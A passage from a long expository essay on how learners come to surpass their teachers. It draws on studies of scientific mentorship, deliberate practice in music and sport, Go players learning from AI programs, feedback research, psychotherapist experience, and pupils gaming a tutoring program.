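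### Supervisors who looked the same on paper

The difficulty with such comparisons is that talented students tend to go to successful supervisors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get round this with records of 37,157 supervisors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They looked for supervisors who were alike on 11 visible measures:

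- discipline, research topics, gender and year of first publication
- number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations) and the standing of the journals they published in
- number of students, number of coauthors and rank of university

The researchers matched each future winner of a scientific prize with supervisors whose records were similar up to the year of the prize. The future winner presumably already had the skills that would lead to the prize, but their record looked no better than the others'. If students could not see the difference either, the future winner's students should have been no more talented than the other supervisors' students.

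The two groups of students looked similar when they graduated. They got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of them showed no significant difference in IQ. But students who graduated before their supervisor's prize were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of the matched supervisors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate the ratio with other factors held constant, including the student's own citations, number of coauthors and university rank, and whether the supervisor belonged to the National Academy. The ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.1.

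The first number comes from comparing everyone who studied under a future winner with everyone who studied under a matched supervisor. The second comes from comparing students who also had similar citations, coauthors and so on, and it is smaller because some of the raw difference was associated with those factors. But 2.1 is not necessarily closer to the supervisor's true effect. If a supervisor teaches students to write papers that other scientists cite, and the citations help them win prizes, the regression attributes that part of the supervisor's effect to citations, which would make 2.1 too low. If future winners attracted better students in ways that nobody recorded, both numbers are too high.

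The regression also showed that students did worse if their supervisor had many students, or if they were among the later ones to graduate. *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) had found something similar among mathematicians, measuring performance by how many students each mathematician trained. Mathematicians whose supervisors had few students trained 37% more students than expected. Among those whose supervisors had many students, mathematicians taught in the first third of their supervisor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer.

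Mathematicians probably know more late in their careers than early on, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the decline. Older supervisors may have had less time or energy for each student, or may have attracted different kinds of students. The study measured how many students people trained, not how good their mathematics was.

### Moving away from the supervisor's work

In Ma and colleagues' regression, students were also more likely to win prizes if their topics were further from their supervisor's, and less likely if they had written a larger share of their papers with the supervisor.

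Ma and colleagues write that going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5. This multiplies the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning, by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. A scientist with a 5% chance of a prize would instead have a chance of about 1.2%. Their regression table gives a larger drop of 2.8 to 3.1, which would multiply the odds by only about 0.05, so the size of the effect is unclear even though both figures show a decrease.

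The share of joint papers is also a poor measure of independence. Suppose two students each write five papers with their supervisor. One publishes a sixth paper alone and leaves research, while the other publishes 200 papers in all. Joint papers make up 83% of the first student's work and 2.5% of the second's, although both worked equally closely with the supervisor as students. Successful scientists usually publish a lot, so their share of joint papers would be low even if independence had done nothing for them. Holding citations constant probably removes only part of this problem.

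Xing and colleagues instead counted the papers students wrote with their supervisors, and separated those from the first five years of a student's career from later ones. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who wrote more joint papers in the early years went on to have more impact, while those who wrote more of them later had less. In physics, even early joint papers were associated with lower impact.

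They also found that students had the most impact when they worked at a moderate distance from their supervisor's topics, and less when they stayed closer or moved further away. Ma and colleagues had fitted a straight line, which could not have shown this peak. The students who overtook their supervisors in total impact typically started with the supervisor's secondary topics and then added new ones of their own. Very few succeeded through a mix of the supervisor's main topics and entirely new ones. A secondary topic may be a good place to start because the supervisor knows enough to help but has left plenty to discover.

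Another way to become independent is to combine what two supervisors know. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mainly in neuroscience, who had trained under one supervisor for a doctorate and another in a temporary research job afterwards. The second supervisor mattered more to their academic success. Researchers also did better if they could combine different expertise from their two supervisors in their own work.

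Economics does not fit this pattern so well. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) followed about 8,000 people with doctorates from eight leading American universities. Students whose research was closer to their supervisor's were more successful, but writing papers with the supervisor made no difference. One measure of closeness was whether the thesis cited the supervisor's work, which many independent theses would also do. The study also looked mainly at the first six years after the doctorate, when continuing a supervisor's work may still be an advantage.

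Independence may be a result of talent as well as a cause of success. A student with good ideas of her own has less reason to continue the supervisor's project, and she would probably have done well anyway. Some students leave their supervisor's topics, fail to find anything and drop out of research. Xing and colleagues' data cover people with long careers, so they don't show how often this happens. Their results describe the route successful scientists took, but taking it could still leave the average student worse off.

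### Ten slow years

For roughly the first ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners published less than the students of the matched supervisors and received fewer citations, an average of 28 a year compared with 37. After that, the future winners' students moved ahead on both measures.

A university that compared the two groups after five years would have ranked them in the wrong order. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, suggests that this is because solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while other scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial work. If he is right, feedback that rewards short-term results would have pushed these students towards safer problems.

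Early results are still of some use. Angrist and Diederichs found that most economists who make a mark do so within six years of their doctorate. They also cite an earlier finding that half the graduates of elite programmes publish almost nothing in that time. An early record may therefore be quite good for identifying people who will hardly publish, but much worse for ranking the rest.

### Did the supervisor make the difference?

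Zuckerman's interviews suggest that some students could recognise a future prizewinner, which Ma and colleagues' argument assumes they could not. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) recounts that most of the laureates had chosen their supervisors carefully, and that those who worked with another laureate had generally done so before either had won. The laureates were just as selective later about their own students. A gifted student who hears a supervisor talk about unfinished work may learn more about that supervisor than 11 public measures can show.

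Chariker and colleagues also found that laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants than other scientists did. We would expect this if laureates are good at teaching, but also if they are good at choosing each other.

Their slow start is some evidence that the future winners' students were not simply better from the beginning. But students who like risky problems would also start slowly, and they may have looked for supervisors who shared that taste rather than learning it from them.

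Angrist and Diederichs tested whether successful supervisors simply attract better students by comparing whole schools over time, much as Hanushek and colleagues compared countries instead of classrooms. Students of prolific supervisors published more, but there was much weaker evidence that a school's graduates did better when it employed more such supervisors. This suggests that successful supervisors largely attract students who would have succeeded anyway. The evidence for a real effect was strongest for the supervisor's own research output.

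Students can also make their supervisors successful. In Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset points out that a professor may be prominent because they worked with great students, whose papers also carry the professor's name. This is a serious problem for a study that identifies good supervisors by prizes they won later, because a brilliant student may have done some of the prizewinning work. Ma and colleagues repeated their comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, and found a ratio of 5.7. This makes it less likely that the result is due to the prize drawing attention to recent students, but committees often honour work that is more than ten years old, so the earlier students may still have contributed to it.

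Prizes are an imperfect measure of scientific ability. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* quotes a statement from the International Congress of Mathematicians that Fields Medal winners were only some of the mathematicians who deserved it. It also reports that prizes have become concentrated among a small network of elite scientists and their students. Some students of prizewinners may win because influential people know their work. Ma and colleagues found a smaller difference in citations than in prizes, with a raw ratio of 1.8, although large ratios are harder to reach for more common achievements.

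### When the professors suddenly left

Universities are unlikely to let researchers assign students to supervisors at random, as an experiment would require. The Nazi government created something closer to an experiment in 1933, when it began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied how the dismissals affected 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938.

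Forty-one of the 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts by the end of 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13, while other departments, including Munich, lost none. When a Nazi minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert about mathematics in Göttingen, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more."

Waldinger measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. He then compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. This removes the effect of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract better students. Some departments, such as Cologne, lost professors who were less cited than their colleagues, so average quality rose. That helped him separate the effect of having worse professors from the effect of having fewer.

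The table shows his estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | 16 percentage points |
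| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These are large effects, and selection is a much less likely explanation than in the other studies. Good students may have avoided Göttingen after 1933, since German students often changed universities. But even the students who finished in 1938 had, on average, entered university in 1930, so many had first chosen a university before the dismissals.

Waldinger's companion study of the dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a professor's local colleagues had no effect on his productivity. If losing professors had harmed students by disrupting the whole department, we would expect the remaining professors to have suffered too. Students evidently depended on the people around them in a way that established scientists did not.

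Waldinger measured the quality of departments, not of individual supervisors, although Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited supervisors suffered most. Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, studied individual supervisors in a leading Japanese physics programme. When a supervisor there retired, moved or died, his students usually stayed and continued under someone else. This change would make little difference if all supervisors were equally good. If they vary, some groups of students will get a better supervisor and speed up while others get a worse one and slow down, so students' progress will vary more even if the average stays the same.

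From the extra variation, Kikuchi and Nakajima estimated that a supervisor who was better by one standard deviation raised students' research progress by at least 0.54 standard deviations, equivalent to about 0.64 more first-author papers in top journals. The result held when they gave students no credit for papers written with their supervisor, so supervisors were not just adding students' names to their own work.

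Together, these two studies are good evidence that the people who train scientists affect how well those scientists do, but much weaker evidence about what those people pass on. Kikuchi and Nakajima count a supervisor as good if the students make progress, whether the supervisor teaches them judgement, gives them promising problems or keeps the laboratory equipment working. The claim that standards and taste matter most still rests mainly on what Zuckerman's laureates remembered.

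## Musicians, athletes and chess players who became better than their coaches

A doctoral student can surpass a supervisor by knowing more about one question, but an Olympic swimmer surpasses her coach at the skill he teaches, usually by a wide margin. Even a coach who was once fast would, at 55, be slower than everyone on the team. Champions still keep their coaches, so coaches must offer something other than a better performance to copy.

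Coaches can help students who outperform them partly because they have a better view. A swimmer can't see her own elbow under water, and a violinist who is reading the next bar has little attention left for how he holds the bow. The coach can stand to one side and just watch. This advantage has little to do with skill, and a video camera can supply some of it.

A coach also chooses what to practise. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) notes that a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, with perhaps one or two of the kind he hits badly. In three hours of practice, a pitcher can throw him several hundred pitches. Whoever plans the practice has to notice which pitches give him trouble, but doesn't need to be able to hit them.

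Most people also stop improving long before they reach their limit. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their performance by 58 to 97% over 20 weeks when they could earn a bonus. A bonus contains no advice about typesetting, so a coach who insists on full effort might likewise help a performer without knowing anything the performer doesn't.

### How finely a coach can judge

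People can often recognise quality they can't produce, and music students depend on this when they practise. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, explain that a student must first be able to imagine how a passage should sound. She then plays it, hears how the result differs and tries again. If she could recognise only what she could already play, practising alone would teach her little. At the next lesson, the teacher helps her hear differences she missed.

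A coach can't reliably judge differences that are small compared with the errors in his marks. Suppose a diving coach's marks have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If two dives differ in quality by d points, the chance that he gives the better one a higher mark is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 98% for a difference of three points, 76% for one point and 56% for 0.2 points. A beginner's dives vary by several points, so this coach is almost as useful to her as a perfect judge. A champion choosing between two techniques that differ by 0.2 points would do only slightly better by relying on his marks than by tossing a coin.

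The coach could get back up to 76% by watching 25 dives of each kind and comparing the averages, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if he consistently overrates a high take-off, watching more dives will only make him more confident in his mistake, and a diver who trusts him will learn to jump too high.

### A new teacher at each stage

In a five-year study, the education professor Benjamin Bloom and his team interviewed 120 of America's top concert pianists, Olympic swimmers, sculptors, tennis players, mathematicians and research neurologists. The Los Angeles Times article *Interviews With 120 Top Artists, Athletes and Scholars* (1985) reports that mothers often told the team another of their children was more gifted, although Bloom had expected stories of great natural gifts.

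Bloom divided the performers' development into three stages. In the first, the child played at the activity for fun, until the parents noticed some promise and arranged lessons. In the second, the student practiced more and more seriously for years, then decided to pursue the activity full-time. The third lasted until the student could make a living from it or gave up. Skycak points out in *Bloom's 3 Stages of Talent Development* that the teacher's level of expertise changed from stage to stage along with the student's.

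Musicians in later studies had also had several teachers. In studies by Ericsson and colleagues, violinists had studied with an average of 4.1 teachers, expert pianists with 4.7 and amateur pianists with three. It is much less surprising, then, that performers surpass their early teachers. A child's first piano teacher can succeed by making the child want to continue, and leave advanced pieces to a later teacher. Judit Polgár first learned chess at home from her father, an amateur player. According to Harvard Business Review's *The Making of an Expert* (2007), she broke Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster by a month and went on to defeat almost all the best male players.

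A teacher who suits one stage of a student's development may cause trouble at the next. Judges assess young musicians mainly on technique and adults on interpretation, and many child prodigies never make the change. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that the prodigies' early training may have been wrong for the later stage.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Bloom concluded that drive, not talent, led to success, but his interviews can't establish that. Like Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, they left out people who had as much drive but didn't succeed. A child can also be less gifted than a sibling and still be far more gifted than most people.

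Ericsson and colleagues added a fourth stage, in which a few performers "go beyond the knowledge of their teachers" and contribute something new. Two leading violinists of Tchaikovsky's time turned down his violin concerto because they thought it was unplayable, but elite violinists now routinely learn it. Tchaikovsky was not a violinist and had set a task he couldn't do himself. Once somebody had managed it, that person could help others learn it.

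### The violinists of Berlin and Cleveland

Ericsson and colleagues used the term "deliberate practice" for exercises that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria. The task has a clear goal that the student understands. The student can do the task alone, gets immediate feedback that shows what to change, and can repeat the task. A teacher guides the practice and fits it to that student. Practice that meets only the first four criteria is called purposeful practice.

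The teacher's knowledge must also be sound. In Ericsson's example, a motivated student who does all the exercises set by an experienced tarot reader is very unlikely to get any better at predicting the future.

To test how much deliberate practice matters, Anders Ericsson and his colleagues studied 30 violinists at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Ten were students whom professors had nominated as possible international soloists, ten were good violinists from the same department, and ten came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. All 30 estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they began. By age 18, the best violinists had practised the most and the future music teachers the least. The researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among the elite. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers*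 later turned their work into the "10,000-hour rule", although Ericsson said there was no evidence for a magic number.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violin students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group each student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups. The researchers also asked how much practice a teacher had designed, which the Berlin study had not. The table gives the average hours up to age 18.

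| Group | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, practice designed by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Macnamara and Maitra calculated that practising alone explained 26% of the variation in skill there, compared with 48% in Berlin. Practice designed by a teacher predicted skill no better, explaining 23%.

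The Cleveland professors may have been asked to separate students who were too similar. Their best students had been successful in more competitions than their good ones, 13.3 against 8.7 on average, but this difference could also be due to chance. If the two groups hardly differed in skill, we have little reason to expect them to have practiced different amounts. The less accomplished students, who averaged 3.2 successful competitions, were clearly behind in both skill and practice.

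It is also hard to tell which practice a teacher designed. In answer to a related criticism, Ericsson explained that the teacher of an advanced student sets a general goal, such as more emphasis in one passage, and the student works out how to achieve it. He counted this as deliberate practice, but a student in Cleveland might well have reported the practice as her own idea.

The Cleveland figures suggest that students gradually take over this part of the teacher's job. Up to age 18, their hours of teacher-designed practice equaled about 70% of their hours of practice alone. In a typical week at the time of the study, the figure was 47%. These proportions are rough, because students could count exercises they did with other people as teacher-designed practice, but they fit Ericsson's account of how musicians develop.

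### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies, covering 11,135 participants, to measure how much of the variation in performance went with variation in hours of practice. According to the corrected results in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 24% of the variation in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions rests on only seven results, and many occupations give people little chance to find out whether they did well. Practice also explained more of the variation in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%).

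Ericsson objected that much of what the studies counted was not deliberate practice. It included activities such as attending lectures and watching sport on television, which nobody had designed for a particular student. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, the share of variation in performance explained by practice rose to 29%, and to 61% after they corrected for measurement error. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* makes a similar objection.

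That correction more than doubles the share, from 29% to 61%. The standard method divides the share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error, so that product would have to be about 0.48. Hambrick and colleagues put the reliability of people's estimates of their practice at 0.8. If the measures of performance were equally reliable, the corrected share would be 0.29/(0.8 × 0.8), or 45%.

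Hambrick and colleagues also complain that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice. In one reply he rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as supporting evidence. Ericsson is right that watching television is not deliberate practice in his sense, but his strict definition leaves very little evidence either way, since even the Berlin study measured only time spent practising alone.

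Practice explains only part of why some people perform better than others. At one chess club in Buenos Aires, players who became masters needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level. Among elite athletes, practice explained only 1% of the differences in performance, partly because athletes at that level differ less from one another.

None of these percentages measures how much teachers contribute. All the violinists in both cities had been taught, usually by several teachers. If everyone in a study had been taught equally well, teaching would explain none of the differences between them, even if nobody could have learned the violin without it.

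### Coaches who used to be stars

Ericsson and Harwell describe a sample of chess players in which those with coaches had higher ratings but also did more serious study alone. Coaching had no additional benefit after accounting for that study. Coaches may have helped by getting players to study, or keen players may have been more likely to hire a coach.

In basketball, a coach's own skill seems to matter. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2008) used data from 15,000 professional games and found that a coach's playing ability about 20 years earlier strongly predicted success. Kahn says in Science 2.0's *In basketball coaching experts make the best leaders* that a former all-star player as coach is worth about six extra places in the league table, although some former stars had losing records.

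Former stars may notice smaller mistakes and find it easier to get players to listen. But good teams may also be more likely to hire them. Berri, Leeds and colleagues found in *The Role of Managers in Team Performance* that several successful basketball coaches owed their records to very talented teams. Goodall and colleagues saw the effect of hiring a former star within 12 months of the coach's arrival. That leaves little time to build a new team, though a famous coach could still attract a few good players.

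Even if the whole effect is real, players could still surpass their coaches. A man who was a star 20 years ago can no longer keep up with the players he trains, but he still knows the game, and that knowledge seems to help people who now play it much better than he does.

### A better judge for Go players

The result of a game gives players feedback that doesn't depend on a coach's opinion, but it contains very little detail. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and each may make more than a hundred moves. The loser knows that something went wrong but not which moves caused the loss.

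Suppose a new opening move raises a chess player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. After n games with each move, the difference in win rates has a standard error of about √(0.25/n + 0.25/n). She would need to play 5,000 games with each move to reduce this error to one percentage point, half the size of the improvement. Few people could detect such an improvement from their own results.

Winning also shows only that a player did better than the opponent. If all the best players make the same mistake, none of them loses because of it, so the mistake can survive for centuries. This seems to have happened in Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke long-standing traditions. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that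 Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero had learned only by playing against itself, so its only feedback was the results of games.

Human players soon had similar programs at home. A program can estimate how each move changes the chance of winning, so a player no longer has to work this out from wins and losses. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

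Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while other players did. Military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise, but this comparison and the timing together make the programs the most likely explanation.

It is less clear what the players learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, so some of the improvement must come from copying. But Shin and colleagues also found that after the programs appeared, more novel play was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes a remarkable increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021.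 Players may have worked out these ideas for themselves once they could test them, but programs may also have suggested moves that were new in human games.

Players who learned this way could surpass their human teachers, but they remain far weaker than the programs. No human has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts the chance of winning from the difference between two players' ratings. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If ratings from games between programs also apply to people, a human rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

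## Learners whose feedback was wrong, late or easy to game

Go players improved within about a year once free programs could show them which of their moves were mistakes. Most learners get worse feedback than that, and some would do better with none. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measurements of the effect of telling people how well they were doing a task. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

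Chance would produce some negative results even if feedback always helped. The 607 measurements drew on 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If the true effect were always 0.41, a comparison of that size would have a standard error of about √(4/39), or 0.32, and only about one result in ten would be negative. More than a third were negative, which is far more than chance would explain, so some of the feedback must have done harm.

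Kluger and DeNisi found no difference, on average, between the effects of telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded, so bad news doesn't explain why some feedback works less well. They suggest that feedback becomes less effective the more it directs attention to the learner and away from the task. Praise tends to do this, and comparison with other people can too. A girl who hears that she came 20th in the class still doesn't know which step of her algebra went wrong, and she may start wondering whether she is good at mathematics.

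*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) updated these results for education, using 994 effects from 435 studies. The average effect was 0.48, and 17% of the effects were negative. Feedback helped more when it contained more information.

| Type of feedback | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | 0.24 | 39 |
| Corrections, such as right or wrong with the correct answer | 0.46 | 238 |
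| Corrections with further information about how the learner was working | 0.99 | 42 |

Of the effects of feedback on motivation, 21% were negative, and most of these came from rewards or punishments that gave pupils no information about their work.

These averages are probably too high. Studies with a control group found an average effect of 0.42, while studies that only tested the same pupils before and after found 0.63, and those pupils would have learned something anyway. Journals also seem to have published fewer of the weak results. The figure of 0.99 comes from a small group of studies that may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it makes sense that pupils benefit from knowing why they were wrong. Simpler feedback also helps. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found that in digital lessons even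 a plain "right" or "wrong" was more effective than no feedback.

Corrections normally come from someone who knows the right answer, so we can learn little from these averages about feedback from people who don't, as in the many professions where there is no answer key.

### Therapists who did not improve with experience

Psychotherapists see hundreds of patients over a career. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) examined whether this practice makes them better, following 170 therapists at the counselling centre of a large American university. They treated 6,591 patients, and their records covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist, though a few covered nearly 18. Patients went mostly to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists did not simply get the hardest cases.

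Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. Their scores improved by 0.94 standard deviations during treatment, about as much as in clinical trials. But therapists' results got slightly worse over time, by 0.012 standard deviations a year. At that rate, each extra year of experience would mean one fewer successful outcome in every 148 patients. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were and for the therapist's caseload and age.

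Of the 170 therapists, 67 had an upward trend, but about half would have had one by chance even if no therapist had changed at all. The study's model gives a better estimate of how much therapists really differed. In it, their yearly trends averaged −0.012, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the trends are normally distributed, about 24% of therapists were truly improving, and even one who was two standard deviations above average gained only about 0.02 a year.

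Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom nevertheless felt that they had developed over their careers. The paper also cites research in which therapists overestimated their effectiveness and failed to notice when patients were getting worse.

A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues, recorded in FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, also found largely no association between therapists' experience and their results. The profession as a whole may not be improving either. *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Miller, Hubble and Chow, 2018) reports that therapy works on average, but that its results have been flat for more than five decades. If so, each generation of therapists has trained the next without making it noticeably better at helping patients.

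### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how people's intuitions mislead them, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

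Nurses who look after premature babies can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified several signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A sick baby soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse who suspects an infection finds out whether she was right.

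Long-term political events lack the regularity that forecasters need to learn from experience. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped them much if large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that sorted professions by whether experience produced expertise. Astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters were among those who did well, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and court judges among those who did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were expert at some parts of their work but not others.

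Therapists may also be expert at only part of their work. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a guide to Kahneman's book, explains that they can see how a patient reacts during a conversation, but may wait years for evidence of whether the treatment worked, and that evidence is often ambiguous. This fits a result from the counselling centre, where the odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% a year as therapists gained experience. A patient who doesn't come back is a prompt and fairly clear sign that something went wrong. However, the improvement was small, and not quite statistically significant when the researchers measured experience by the number of patients.

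### Why scores were not enough

Late or missing feedback can't fully explain the results at the counselling centre, because therapists there could see each patient's questionnaire scores as treatment went on. Some may have ignored the scores, as they were free to do, but even a conscientious therapist would have found it hard to learn much from them.

Patients get better or worse for many reasons, and which therapist they saw accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their results. Suppose a therapist tries a new technique that adds 0.1 standard deviations to the average patient's improvement. Improvement varied between patients with a standard deviation of 1.1, so after n patients with the technique and n without, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

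1.1 × √(2/n)

The therapist would need 968 patients of each kind to bring this down to 0.05, half the size of the benefit, but the average therapist in the study had 39 patients altogether. The therapist also can't tell from the scores what they should have done differently, just as a Go player can't tell from a loss which move was the mistake.

Therapists may improve more when they get more helpful feedback. Another study from 2016, by some of the same researchers, followed therapists who had a clearer feedback system and suggested that therapists can improve with experience. But comparing the two studies gives only weak evidence that feedback made the difference, because the workplaces may have differed in other ways, such as training or the kinds of patients they saw. Both studies also covered only a short part of each therapist's career, less than five years on average.

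Outcome data can also help patients without teaching therapists anything. A therapist who is warned that a patient is deteriorating can change the treatment, and that patient may recover. If the therapist does no better with the next patient until another warning arrives, the improvement depends on the warnings, and the therapist's results would fall back without them.

### A formula that outdid the clinician it copied

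Errors in a teacher's judgements can be easier to overcome. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which a psychologist, also called Goldberg, gave 29 clinicians the personality-test results of 861 patients. Each clinician judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then worked out a formula for each clinician that predicted their judgements from the test's 11 scales.

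Goldberg fitted each formula to one clinician's judgments, not to the patients' real diagnoses. On new cases, nearly every formula was still more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on.

Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. People often reach different conclusions when shown the same case twice, perhaps because they are tired or have just seen a very different patient. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case. It keeps the regular part of the clinician's judgement and leaves out the rest, much as Simon kept his parents' usual signs and dropped their occasional mistakes. The formulas had no other teacher and no feedback on outcomes, so this is an unusually clear case of a student surpassing its teacher.

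Like Simon, though, a formula keeps its teacher's consistent errors. If a clinician always gives one scale too much weight, so will the formula.

With enough examples, a learner can average out scattered errors in feedback, but a learner who gets no feedback has nothing to average and is likely to stay close to the level his teacher left him at. He may still become more confident. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure that he understood the next candidate. A therapist who never sees such statistics has even less reason to doubt himself.

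Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them. Each case made him more certain of his skill, and a student who learned from him would have had the same experience.

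### Pupils who gamed the tutor

Unlike the physician, who did not know that his feedback was misleading, some learners knowingly get good results without the skill those results are supposed to measure. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 American pupils, aged about 12 to 14, use a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. The program set problems, marked each step and gave hints to pupils who were stuck.

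A pupil could get through a problem without thinking about it by asking for hints until the program gave the answer, or by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted a number. The researchers called this gaming the system. To see how common it was, two observers watched pupils one at a time, for 20 seconds each, while pretending to look at somebody else.

Pupils spent 3% of their time gaming the system and 11% chatting about other things, but gaming was more strongly linked to low scores on the final test. Its correlation with the score was −0.38. The correlation for chatting was −0.19, which could have been due to chance. If wasted time were the main problem, chatting should have had the stronger link.

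Eight pupils often gamed the system. They averaged 8% before using the program and 44% afterwards. Another 24 pupils started about as low, at 7%, but were never seen gaming it, and they reached 68%. With so few pupils, the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.10).

Confusion may also have caused some of the gaming. Pupils who talked to the teacher or a classmate about the mathematics tended to game the system. They too did worse on the final test, presumably because confused pupils ask for help. A starting score of 8% doesn't show whether a pupil nearly understands scatterplots or has no idea, so the 24 pupils may have been closer to understanding from the start.

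Even so, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 is very unlikely to teach anyone to draw a scatterplot. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that between 10 and 40% of students do something like this at least some of the time. This could happen even if the program marked every answer correctly, because it let pupils move on when they entered the right answer, however they had found it. For a pupil who mainly wanted to move on, guessing was quicker than learning.

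### Better exam results, worse later courses

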